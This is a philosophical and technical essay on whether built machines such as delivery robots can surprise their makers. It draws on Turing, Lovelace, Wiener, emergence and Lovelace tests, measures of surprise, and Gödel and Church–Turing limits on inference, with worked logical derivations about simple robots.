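# Can Robots Surprise Their Makers? Unexpected Behaviour in Built Systems and the Limits of Complete Inference

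## The question and the logic it needs

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under the control of a program. Its makers wrote or chose the program, picked the sensors and motors, and can in principle read the full description of what they built. Can the robot still surprise them? Could it do so even if they worked out everything that follows from that description? Much of the answer depends on results about proof and computation from the 1930s.

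Delivery robots are an everyday example. In March 2026, two robots from different companies broke the glass of two Chicago bus shelters within about two days. Videos show the first, a Serve Robotics machine, driving almost halfway past a shelter and then veering into it, according to Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters*. The second belonged to Coco Robotics, which called the crash the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. When the reports came out, neither company had explained the cause, and Coco had opened an internal investigation.

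It may seem odd that a company has to investigate its own product, even though makers seldom know everything about what they build. Coco, for example, had announced less than two weeks earlier that it would adopt a visual positioning system from another firm, Niantic Spatial, though neither report establishes that this played any part in the swerve. We can simplify the case by supposing that the makers have every line of the code, know the circuits, and have a log of everything the sensors registered that day. The swerve then follows from information they already have, so what was left to surprise them?

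One answer is that nothing was left, and the makers had not done the calculations. *Thinking And Machines* (1957), a discussion note in the journal *Philosophy*, makes this point against F. H. George, who had made large claims for his machines. Its test is whether any machine has produced a response that is "incalculable", given how its builders made it and what they fed into it. The response must be missing from the results of a calculation that someone has actually done, and neither chance nor breakdown may account for it. For a single response this test looks impossible to pass, since a correct calculation, carried far enough, will include whatever the construction and the input determine. But the argument assumes that the description of the machine is correct and that someone can carry out the calculation. It also concerns one response at one time, whereas makers often want to know about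 all times at once.

### What the maker knows

"Knowing the code" runs together several bodies of knowledge. The design description is the formal account of how the system is built: program, parameters and a model of the hardware. The environment model contains the assumptions about the world and the inputs on which a piece of reasoning relies, for instance that the kerb is where the map has it, or that a pane of glass produces an echo in the range sensor. The background theory is the mathematics that the maker takes for granted, such as the axioms of arithmetic. The specification is of a different character, because it is a formal statement of what the system is required to do or avoid, and a robot can violate it while conforming to its design description in every detail. (When *Thinking And Machines* mentions the "specification" of a machine, it means the design description.)

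Software engineers have had practical reasons to keep these apart. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, placed requirements in the environment, not in the machine. He treated a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that gives programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. Pamela Zave traces the mature division between requirements, specifications and domain knowledge to a paper she and Jackson published the same year.

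The bus shelters show why the division matters. "No shelter gets broken" is a condition on the street, while "the motors stop whenever the range sensor reads less than half a metre" is a condition on signals that a programmer can handle. Meeting the second condition guarantees the first only if the sensor detects glass and the robot can brake within half a metre. Reading the code can't confirm these assumptions because they depend on the glass, tyres and pavement.

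### Entailment, derivation and soundness

Premises entail a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which the premises are all true. For example, suppose one premise is that whenever the range reading is below 50 centimetres, the motor is off at the next step, and another is that the reading at step 12 is 31 centimetres. Together they entail that the motor is off at step 13, whether or not anyone has noticed and whatever else may be true of the robot.

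A derivation is a finite, checkable chain of steps that leads from the premises to the claim by fixed rules, and a person or a program has to produce it. Premises may entail a great deal that nobody has derived, just as the rules of chess and a given position may determine that White can force a win even though both players overlook it.

A system of rules is sound if it derives from any premises only what those premises entail. Soundness makes derivations useful, but it doesn't ensure that the premises are true. If the premise about the motor is false because a relay sticks, a correct derivation will still lead to the conclusion that the motor is off, even though the robot is moving. Conversely, a proof system is complete if its rules can derive everything the premises entail.

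First-order logic is the standard formal language for such reasoning. It has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). The quantifiers range over individual things and not over properties of things, which is what "first-order" means. The premise about the motor becomes

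∀t (Near(t) → Off(t + 1)),

that is, for every step t, if an obstacle is near at t, the motor is off at t + 1. The rules of inference depend only on the shape of such formulas, so a computer can check a derivation without any grasp of motors or obstacles.

The corresponding idealisation of a program is the Turing machine. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) defines it as a device with a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its present condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it shifts one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example has a table of four lines and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end, leaving a blank square after each figure. He called the contents of the tape, the position of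 the scanned square and the internal condition together the machine's "complete configuration". Given unlimited tape, such machines can carry out any algorithm, so theorems about them bear on programs in general.

Unlike Turing's machines, a robot keeps receiving new input while it runs. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, model a robot as a program that repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The program and the robot's current state, which includes its current sensor signals, determine each action, and every cycle ends in an action after a finite time. If the program also draws random numbers, one can count them as inputs.

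### The maker's task, and where surprise can enter

The maker's task now has a definite form:

background theory + design description + environment model, therefore a claim about behaviour.

The "therefore" can mean entailment or derivation, and the difference is important. The specification supplies the conclusion the maker wants to reach, not a premise.

Turing showed that a design description can serve as a premise quite literally. He turned each line of a machine's table into a formula of first-order logic. The first line of the example above directs the machine, in condition b on a blank square, to print 0, move right and pass into condition c. With words in place of his letters, and with x and x′ for stages of the run and y and y′ for squares, the formula is roughly:

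For all x, x′, y and y′, if Condition-b(x), Scans(x, y), Blank(x, y), Next(x, x′) and Right(y, y′), then Condition-c(x′), Scans(x′, y′) and Zero(x′, y), and every other square has the same symbol at x′ as at x.

The formulas for all the lines, together with one for the blank tape and the starting condition, form a set of premises from which a logician can derive what the machine does.

Surprise can enter this scheme at several places, most familiarly through a claim that follows from the premises but that nobody has derived. In his later reply to Ada Lovelace, as *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) describes it, Turing said that computers surprised him all the time because his own calculations were incomplete. A second Chicago incident may be an example. At the end of August 2026, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment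 error'* (2026) reports the company's explanation that an error caused several robots to reroute simultaneously as they left their station. A rerouting rule that works well for one robot can have this consequence for several, and someone who pictures only one robot would not see it in the rule. However, the phrase "deployment error" is too vague to show whether this is what happened, since it could equally describe a wrong setting or a bad map.

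A claim about the robot can also be true but impossible to derive from the maker's premises, however carefully the maker reasons. Gödel showed in 1931 that the formal system of *Principia Mathematica* contains sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. Some claims about programs likewise can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of premises.

In other cases, a derivation exists but is too long to carry out. A robot with twenty on–off sensors that makes ten decisions a second can face 2²⁰ combinations of readings, about a million, at each decision. One second therefore allows 2²⁰⁰ different input histories, a 61-digit number and far too many to check one at a time. A cleverer derivation may treat vast numbers of histories together, but there is no guarantee that a short one exists.

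A robot can also surprise its maker because a premise is false or missing. If the maker wrongly assumes that the sensor detects wet glass, the result may be a confident but mistaken prediction. If nobody recorded how the robot brakes on a slope, the remaining premises may entail neither that it stops in time nor that it fails to. Better inference helps with these faults only when it exposes a contradiction or shows which assumption a proof would need. The swerve into the shelter may have involved a false or missing premise, or it may have been a consequence that nobody had derived. The published facts don't show which.

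Finally, the behaviour may follow from a correct description and still break the specification, or satisfy the specification and defeat the intention behind it. On 15 June 2026 Dot, a DoorDash delivery robot, drove into a police operation in Arizona, past officers who were trying to turn it back, and stayed until a technician came to remove it. DoorDash's spokesperson, in Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026), maintained that the robot had done exactly what it was trained to do and had "stopped and waited safely". That defends the waiting better than the driving in. But even if the spokesperson was right, a maker who had derived everything that follows from the description would have known beforehand only that Dot would stand still in such a place. To see that this was unwelcome, the maker would also have needed a statement of what the police require of a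 vehicle at a cordon. Comparing the derived behaviour with the written specification can reveal a breach of the specification, but not a conflict with an intention that nobody wrote down.

### Act claims and never claims

The claim on the right of the schema can take two forms, which make very different demands on the maker. An act claim concerns what the robot does at a stated step, given its inputs up to then, such as "at step 4,000, after these readings, the robot turns left." A never claim rules out a behaviour at every step, such as "the robot never enters the roadway while the pedestrian light is red, however long it runs."

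*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), a preprint on autonomous agents, uses the name External Prediction Problem for the question whether an agent and its environment will ever reach a combined state with some property P. Let s_A(t) and s_E(t) be the states of the agent and the environment at time t, and let P have value 1 if the pair of states has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The question is then whether ∃t: P(s_A(t), s_E(t)) = 1. A never claim is the answer "no": for every t, P(s_A(t), s_E(t)) = 0. An act claim is about P at a single time, t = n. Both formulas include the environment's state, but the act claim takes the inputs as given, while a maker who wants a guarantee for the street has to cover every course of events that the environment model allows.

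One can settle an act claim by running the program on the recorded inputs for n steps. This procedure cannot establish a never claim. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains why with the example of an emulator, a program that executes another program step by step to find out whether it stops. If the other program stops at step N, the emulator detects this when it reaches that step, but if the program never stops, the emulator never gives an answer. Similarly, a maker who watches a simulated robot for a million steps would refute the never claim by seeing it enter the roadway once, but if it stays out the whole time, it could still enter at the next step.

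A proof can sometimes establish what watching a machine run cannot. For example, we can prove that Turing's four-line machine never prints two 1s in succession, because its four conditions always repeat in the same order and each round prints one 0 and then one 1. The proof uses mathematical induction, the principle that whatever holds at the first stage and passes from each stage to the next holds at every stage. Induction is part of the background theory, not the machine's table.

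Turing's paper considers machines whose tables are known completely. For each number n, a machine's n-th complete configuration can be derived from the formulas for the machine, because the starting formula gives the first configuration and the lines of the table lead from each one to the next. But Turing showed that no general process can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0.

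Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann ask whether an observer who inspects and monitors a robot's program can tell that the robot will always obey given rules of law or ethics. They are asking about a never claim, that the robot will at no time break those rules. Explaining why a robot steered into a bus shelter on a particular day involves act claims. An engineer with an accurate design description and a full log of the inputs can replay the run and find the step at which the wheels turned.

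## What it means for a machine to surprise its maker

Whether a robot can surprise its maker depends partly on what counts as a surprise. Some writers mean only that the maker did not expect the behaviour. Others require more, for instance that the maker cannot explain it even afterwards.

An imaginary robot patrols a ring-shaped corridor around a courtyard, always in the same direction, and follows two rules. If its gripper is empty when it reaches a place with cans, it picks one up. If it is already carrying a can, it puts that can down there. After either action it drives on. If its maker leaves four cans at four separate places, the robot spends its first lap carrying the first can to the second and the third to the fourth, which makes two pairs. Over the next two laps it moves the cans of the first pair, one at a time, to the other pair. All four are then in one heap, and from then on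 the robot repeatedly takes a can from the heap, carries it once around the courtyard and puts it back.

Trials with two, three and five cans also end in a single heap, so the maker comes to think of the machine as a tidying robot. Then someone leaves six cans. The first lap makes three pairs. On the second lap the robot moves a can from the first pair to the second and picks one up from the third. On the third lap it puts that can down at the first location and moves one from the second to the third. There are now three pairs again and the gripper is empty, so the robot repeats these two laps indefinitely and never gathers the six cans into one heap. This outcome followed from the two rules and the starting positions, so the maker could have derived it in advance with pencil and paper.

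### Originating and surprising

According to the oldest account, the robot has done nothing of its own. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The second remark doesn't literally rule out the engine doing other things too, but readers have usually taken it to mean that the engine could do only what we know how to order. Read that way, the remark fits the robot's orders better than their consequences, because the maker knew how to order the lifting and the putting down, but nobody knew that those orders would also produce three heaps.

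In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed with Douglas Hartree, who had quoted Lovelace the year before, that her objection reflected the evidence available to her and proved nothing about every possible machine. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that could originate things. He answered the claim that a machine never does anything "really new" by asking who can be certain that their own original work did not come from what they had been taught. He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it directly by testifying that machines often surprised him.

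Turing attributed his surprise to two different mistakes. Sometimes he did not calculate enough to know what to expect. At other times he calculated carelessly: he would assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. The maker of the can robot made the first mistake by not working out a consequence. The voltage assumption was a false premise, and a perfect reasoner who started from it would reach the same wrong expectation. Turing blamed both mistakes on his own haste. The difference between them was unimportant for his purpose, but it matters to a maker who hopes that better inference will end surprises.

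He expected his critic to answer that such surprises come from a "creative mental act" in the observer and are no credit to the machine. He replied that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. That seems fair, but it implies that surprise depends on the observer as well as the event, so frequent surprises may show little more than that the observer is in a hurry. The three heaps surprise our maker, but they would not surprise a patient child who had tried out the rules with six coins on the rim of a plate.

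Turing thought people deny that machines can surprise anyone because they assume that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this assumption, which he called useful in many circumstances but false. It also leads people to see no value in merely working out consequences. In terms of proof, the fallacy is to treat everything the premises entail as if someone had already derived it.

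Later in the paper Turing turned to machines that learn. The teacher of such a machine, he thought, would often know very little of what was going on inside it, while still being able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. There is an apparent paradox here, because the rules of a machine are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they leave no room for learning to change them. Turing's solution was that learning alters only humbler rules, which hold for a time, and leaves the governing ones as they were. A learning machine is therefore no exception to the principle that design and inputs together determine behaviour. It differs in how much of that behaviour a teacher can follow. (Turing also defied anyone to predict the replies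 of a small program he had written, but that was a challenge to people who saw only the replies, not to someone who had the program.)

### What goes into a machine and what comes out

Ten years later the argument moved to the journal *Science*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He thought the belief encouraged people to assume they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

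Wiener's main evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to such things as pieces gained and mobility, and chooses the move with the highest total. An opponent soon notices how rigid it is. A learning program periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games won. It then plays with the new weights, so tricks that used to beat it may fail. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers, using tactics the programmers may not have foreseen at all. They were still weak in the end game, which he attributed to their using the same strategy at every stage.

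Wiener conceded that perhaps nobody can build a machine whose behaviour people could not eventually understand. But they might understand it only after the machine had finished its task, or some generations later. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory's behaviour is not obscure, but the owner finds out too late. Wiener therefore wanted human understanding of machines to develop at the same pace as their performance.

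Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose checkers program had made the subject famous, published a refutation in *Science* later that year. He insisted that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules that the programmer laid down. Two decades later, in comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) contrasted it with Wiener's *Science* article, where he found "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred the Wiener of the early 1950s, who had attributed the dangers of machines to human stupidity and shortcomings in material form, and he thought this conclusion still held although computers had become far more complex.

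Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about checkers than their tone suggests. Samuel wrote the rules for adjusting the weights, the record of games supplied the data, and together these determined the weights. In that sense, everything the program produced had been put into it, though some of it came from opponents rather than the programmer. But nobody knew the weights until the program had calculated them. "Put in" can refer to the premises alone or to everything they entail. Samuel's principle is true in the wider sense, but Wiener was asking what a person has worked out by the time it is needed.

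Samuel was surely right that an unforeseen strategy is no evidence that the machine has a will, but Wiener's factory has no will either and still ruins its owner. Wiener adds to Turing's reply that the maker has to work out the consequences of the rules before the machine produces them. The can robot's maker has enough time, since working out three laps on paper takes a minute or two and the robot needs longer to drive them. If the robot finished a lap in a millisecond, the same maker, working from the same rules on paper, would learn about the heaps only after they had formed.

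### Two languages for one machine

By the 1990s many roboticists were building machines out of simple reactions and then watching what the reactions added up to. The roboticist Ronald Arkin found something puzzling in this: the functions that coordinate such a robot's behaviours are algorithms and contain no surprises, so why couldn't their makers predict exactly what the robots would do? Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed an answer in 1999 in the form of an emergence test, a set of conditions for calling the behaviour of a built system emergent. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied it to robots. The conditions are as follows:

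- Design: the designer constructs the system by describing local, elementary interactions between its components in a language L1.
- Observation: an observer who is fully aware of the design describes the global behaviour of the running system, over a period of time, in a language L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour observed in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who therefore experiences surprise.

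The designer and the observer may be the same person. For the can robot, L1 has words for an empty or full gripper and for picking up and putting down, while L2 has words for heaps and their number. The maker knows both rules, neither of which mentions a heap, and still doesn't see why six cans should behave differently from five, so at that moment the robot meets all the conditions.

The can robot does not meet the conditions for long. Ronald and Sipper point out that people are easy to surprise, and that what matters is how quickly the surprise fades or how hard the observer has to work to connect L1 with L2. For the can robot, the observer only has to work through three laps on paper. The test sets no minimum, so it is better at ranking cases than at sorting them into emergent and not emergent. Its inventors also accept that emergence can subside as engineers gain experience with a technique.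 A machine can therefore lose the label without being changed, so the label must describe the machine together with its observers.

Ronald and Sipper distinguish three grades of surprise and illustrate the mildest, which they call "unsurprise", with a mail cart. A company wants to automate post delivery in a large office building with carts that follow lines painted on the floor. The client asks in L2 for carts that visit certain areas at least once a round, avoid getting stuck and leave people room to walk. The engineer specifies the layout of the lines in L1. Geometry and experience with such carts give good reason to believe that the layout will produce the requested behaviour, so nobody is amazed when it does.

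The company's president is pleased with the cart and orders a robot to clear paper and drink cans from the floors of the research department at night. This time the engineer uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate controllers, scores each by how well it performs, makes varied copies of the better ones and repeats the process. The score is usually expressed in L2, since it measures something like the litter collected and not the wiring that collects it. Tests show that the finished robot clears 72% of the items it finds, a figure Ronald and Sipper invented for the scenario. The president is ready to pay, but the engineer watches the robot's strange trajectories and cannot fully explain its success in terms of sensors, motors and control algorithms. If the company moves to another building, the engineer can only evolve the robot again. This is "unsurprising surprise",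 which persists but stays within known bounds, "as though you were planning your own surprise birthday party".

This engineer correctly expected the robot to clear about 72% of the litter but lacks an explanation for the result. Turing, by contrast, lacked a correct forecast when the voltages differed. The can robot's maker made a forecast that failed, but an explanation was available within minutes.

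The strongest grade, "surprising surprise", leaves the observer utterly taken aback. *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, a companion paper by Ronald and Sipper from 2000, describes an imaginary neural-network face scanner that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at the entrance to city hall. These figures are invented too. The engineers discover that the lighting was different, which is an explanation in L2, but they cannot say what went wrong among the neurons and their connections. This grade of surprise is almost always bad news for engineers, though researchers who hope to create new forms of life in computers would welcome it.

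Ronald and Sipper conclude that a company should strictly review its testing of any product containing emergent technology before launch, because it has no theory of the limits within which the product can be trusted. This advice is sensible but limited, since a test shows only what a system did in the runs someone tried. Good results with two, three, four and five cans misled the maker of the can robot.

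### When the maker cannot explain the output

The sole criterion of the Lovelace Test of 2001 is that a machine's makers cannot explain what it did. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* to replace Turing's imitation game, which they thought had encouraged programmers to build tricksters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they also called Turing's answer to Lovelace, which appealed to surprise, "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. A computer may do something its programmers did not intend because they were careless or not clever enough, or because the hardware failed, but in none of these cases has it originated anything.

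Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, states the conditions of the original test. An artificial agent a, designed by a human h, passes if and only if:

1. a outputs o;
2. a's outputting o is the result of processes that a can repeat, and not of a fluke hardware error;
3. neither h nor anyone else with the same knowledge and resources can explain how a came to produce o.

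Condition 2 excludes breakdowns, and condition 3 excludes surprises due only to carelessness, which a more careful person with the same knowledge would be able to explain. The can robot fails condition 3, and so do the machines that surprised Turing, if a more careful engineer with his knowledge could have found the voltage.

Riedl reports the criticism that no agent can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build an agent can also explain its output, given enough time. The criticism also covers learning systems, since the maker can deduce which data the system needed to produce that output. In a comment in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Turing Test of Computer Intelligence Is Too Easy*, he was slightly more cautious, saying it was "very unlikely" that a programmer couldn't work out how the program had created something. The criticism looks compelling if the maker can replay the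 run from a full trace, which records every step with its inputs and any random numbers.

A lot depends on the phrase "sufficient time", though. Condition 3 allows only the maker h's resources, and explaining a machine can take far longer than building it. A ten-line program can run for a month and leave a trace that nobody could read in a lifetime. It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. A complete trace of the evolved litter robot would list every sensor reading and motor command of the night. The engineer in the story could have had such a list at any time and would still have wondered how those commands amounted to hunting for litter. If a trace is enough, no program can pass, and the test repeats Lovelace's verdict without adding evidence for it. If a person must be able to grasp the explanation, the litter robot passes until somebody understands it, then stops passing although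 it has not changed.

Bringsjord himself seems to require more than a designer who cannot explain a system's output. In an interview with Mind Matters (2020), he agreed that surprising results, even from deep learning, do not amount to creativity, because engineers set up the learning process in a highly premeditated and rigid way. This standard concerns where the set-up came from, and people may not meet it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point, in Turing's defence, that biology and genetic inheritance constrain human beings, perhaps in just the way that programs constrain computers. It finds origination in ordinary conversation, whenever someone produces a new sentence that suits the occasion, and leaves open whether a computer can do the same.

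Riedl's own remedy, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, leaves the architect out. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. One of Riedl's examples is a story in which a boy loves a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The agent passes the round if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is the chosen type of artefact and meets the constraints. The result doesn't have to be better than what an average unskilled person could produce, and a referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for such a person. Each round adds a constraint until the agent fails.

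If n_i is the number of the round in which the agent first fails evaluator i, and H is the set of evaluators, the agent's score is

Σ n_i / |H|.

If three evaluators see the agent fail in rounds 4, 6 and 8, its score is 6. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but n_i includes the failed round, so the agent has passed only 5 on average. The slip does not affect comparisons between agents. The test has no pass mark, so it can rank agents without certifying any of them as intelligent.

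Georgia Tech, Riedl's university, presented it as an advantage that evaluators no longer have to judge whether the artefact was surprising. Surprise still plays an indirect part, because a sceptical evaluator will choose demands that the agent seems unlikely to meet and should be surprised when it meets them. But this evaluator may know nothing about the program. The new test is much easier to run, though *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how people receive AI-generated art, still describes both versions. However, Lovelace 2.0 does not test whether a robot's maker can explain its behaviour. A story-writing program could pass repeatedly while its architect explained every sentence. Nobody can explain how the evolved litter robot hunts, yet it would fail the first time it was asked for a poem.

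### Surprise and the revision of beliefs

Some surprises are also deeper than others, which is why the legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix thinks Turing's reply "a bit quick". In *Taking Turing by Surprise?*, she writes that a surprise in the prosaic sense is anything we failed to anticipate, and that we have such surprises all the time because our capacity to store and process data is limited. She is interested in surprises that lead people to reconsider their understanding of themselves, the world or their place in it, which can include events they saw coming. She does not require origination out of nothing. People develop their norms from earlier norms, and she compares this to the way some computers learn from their surroundings.

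The depth of a surprise is hard to measure. One could borrow the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a sphere and say that a surprise is deeper the closer it is to the centre, because more of the other beliefs then have to change. Delacroix notes that this measure can miss a deep surprise, since someone who hears herself sing for the first time may shed years of self-deprecation even though few of her other beliefs depended on how she sounded. By Delacroix's standard, the three heaps are probably a trivial surprise, unless they lead the maker to give up a habit of treating four good trials as proof. The standard helps identify which surprises are worth having, but not which ones a maker could have foreseen.

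Researchers in machine learning have ways to measure surprise, and two of their measures correspond roughly to Delacroix's distinction. The Shannon surprise of an observation x is −log₂ p(x) bits, so less probable observations have higher values. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes the probabilities of the models that might account for it. Suppose the maker of the can robot is 90% confident that the cans always end in one heap, and 10% confident that the outcome depends on the number of cans, in which case six cans would have an even chance of ending in three heaps. The probability of three heaps from six cans is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the Shannon surprise is about 4.3 bits. Seeing three heaps rules out the first idea and raises the probability of the second from 0.1 to 1, so the Bayesian surprise, in its usual form, is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits.

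These numbers apply to a maker who has not worked through the three laps. For a maker who has, p(x) is 1 and both surprises are zero. The standard axioms of probability require anyone who is certain of some premises to give probability 1 to everything those premises entail, so the ordinary mathematics of belief builds in the fallacy that Turing described.

We can therefore compare a robot's behaviour with what a particular person believed beforehand, or with everything derivable from the background theory, the design description, the environment model and the record of inputs. A person's beliefs depend on how much they have calculated, guessed or forgotten, but what is derivable is the same for all makers who share those premises, however diligent they are. The three heaps surprised the robot's maker, even though they could be derived from the premises.

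A robot can surprise its maker more than it surprises a technician. Suppose a robot's design description entails that cans will end up in three places, but its worn gripper drops one between two heaps, making a fourth. The description does not mention wear. A technician who has serviced such grippers half expects a dropped can. A maker who has derived every consequence of the description and trusts it completely has given the fourth place a probability of zero, so the Shannon surprise has no finite value.

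## What a complete proof system can settle

The best argument that complete inference would end surprise starts from a theorem. In his doctoral dissertation of 1929, Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic has a complete proof system. Whenever premises entail a claim, some derivation by a fixed set of rules leads from the premises to the claim. With Γ for the premises, φ for the claim, ⊨ for entailment and ⊢ for derivability, the theorem is

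if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

Soundness is the converse, so for first-order logic entailment and derivability coincide.

Premises entail a claim if the claim is true in every situation where the premises are true. There are usually infinitely many of these situations, but the completeness theorem guarantees that any claim entailed by premises in first-order logic has a finite derivation from them. So if someone wrote the code, the hardware model and the sensor log in first-order logic, and the swerve into the Chicago bus shelter followed from them, then a derivation of the swerve exists, even if no engineer ever finds it.

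### Complete rules and complete axioms

Two years later Gödel published his incompleteness theorem, which does not contradict the completeness theorem because it uses "complete" in a different sense. So far the word has described the rules of a proof system. The incompleteness theorem is about the axioms of arithmetic. A set of axioms, called a theory, is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language.

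For example, a theory whose only premise is that robot A has a charged battery is incomplete if its language can also describe robot B, because the premise neither proves nor refutes that B's battery is charged. The incompleteness comes from the premise, not the rules. When A's battery is charged, B's could be charged or flat, so rules that derived either answer would be unsound.

Arithmetic has the same gap, though less visibly. The usual first-order axioms are true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true in "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Gödel's sentence is true of the ordinary numbers but false in some non-standard structure, so the axioms don't entail it and the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee a derivation. Similarly, a maker who had drawn every consequence of the premises might still not know the whole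 truth about the robot, because the premises may not entail all of it.

### Finding out that a claim does not follow

A complete proof system also provides a way to search for proofs. Since derivations are finite and checkable, a program can go through all possible texts in order of length and keep the ones that are correct derivations. Turing described a machine of this kind, which proves all the provable formulas one after another. If a claim or its negation follows from the maker's premises, the program will eventually derive it, and the maker can then stop, assuming that the premises are consistent. But if neither follows, the program runs for ever, and the maker can't tell from how long it has run whether an answer is still to come.

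In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing independently proved that no general test can tell whether a formula is provable. For each machine M, Turing constructed a formula Un(M) which, read as he intended, means that M prints a 0 at some stage. He showed that the formula is provable exactly when M prints a 0. A general test of provability would therefore reveal whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and he had already shown that no general process can do that. He stressed that his result differed from Gödel's, which concerned the sentences of one system, while his own was that no method sorts all formulas into the provable and the unprovable.

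A maker can therefore find a derivation to confirm that a claim follows, but has no general procedure for recognising that a claim doesn't follow.

### What a richer language costs

A maker might try to exclude the non-standard structures by using a stronger language, second-order logic, which quantifies over sets of objects as well as over objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* distinguishes two ways to interpret "for every set of objects". Under one of these, standard semantics, the phrase always covers all the sets there are. The maker can then state the principle of induction as one axiom: any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. No non-standard structure satisfies this axiom, because its ordinary numbers would form a set that meets both conditions but leaves out the non-standard numbers.

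The second-order axioms therefore entail every truth of arithmetic, so no proof system can be complete for them. If one were, a program could list all the consequences of the axioms, including every truth of arithmetic. A theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936 rules this out, as Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*.

The alternative, which Leon Henkin introduced, lets the set quantifiers range over a chosen collection that need not include every set. *Second Order Logic*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a complete proof system then exists, because one can reinterpret Henkin's structures as first-order ones. But the non-standard structures also return. Some philosophers conclude from the lack of a complete system that second-order logic with standard semantics is not really logic. *First-order logic, second-order logic, and completeness* (2004) rejects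 that conclusion, and this seems right, since a language can have a clear notion of entailment without rules that capture all of it. Whatever we call the language, second-order premises may entail more than any set of rules can derive, and a maker who uses first-order premises instead may find that they entail less than intended.

### A run written out as a proof

These limits do not apply to act claims about a fully described digital machine with known inputs. Consider a small cleaning robot that either drives or turns at each step, and whose sensor registers whether an obstacle is near. Its design description has four lines:

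- (A) ∀t (Drive(t) ∧ ¬Near(t) → Drive(t + 1))
- (B) ∀t (Drive(t) ∧ Near(t) → Turn(t + 1))
- (C) ∀t (Turn(t) → Drive(t + 1))
- (D) ∀t ¬(Drive(t) ∧ Turn(t))

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The robot is driving at step 0. According to the log, nothing was near at step 0, and an obstacle was near at steps 1 and 2. The proof of what it does at step 3 runs as follows:

1. Drive(0), from the starting condition.
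2. ¬Near(0), from the log.
3. Drive(1), from 1 and 2 by (A) with t = 0.
4. Near(1), from the log.
5. Turn(2), from 3 and 4 by (B) with t = 1.
6. Drive(3), from 5 by (C) with t = 2.
7. ¬Turn(3), from 6 by (D) with t = 3.

The robot drives at step 3 even though an obstacle was near at step 2. This may surprise anyone who thinks of it as the robot that turns away from obstacles. It drives because, under line (C), a turning robot always drives next, whatever the sensor reading. The log includes the reading at step 2, but the proof doesn't use it.

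The same method works for longer runs and more complicated robots. Each state leads to the next, as in Turing's machines, except that the log supplies the inputs at every step. We can therefore derive the state and the action at every step. If an act claim is false, we can refute it by deriving what the machine does instead. The search through all derivations therefore always ends for an act claim, though it may never end for claims in general. Running the program on the logged inputs is the same calculation with less writing.

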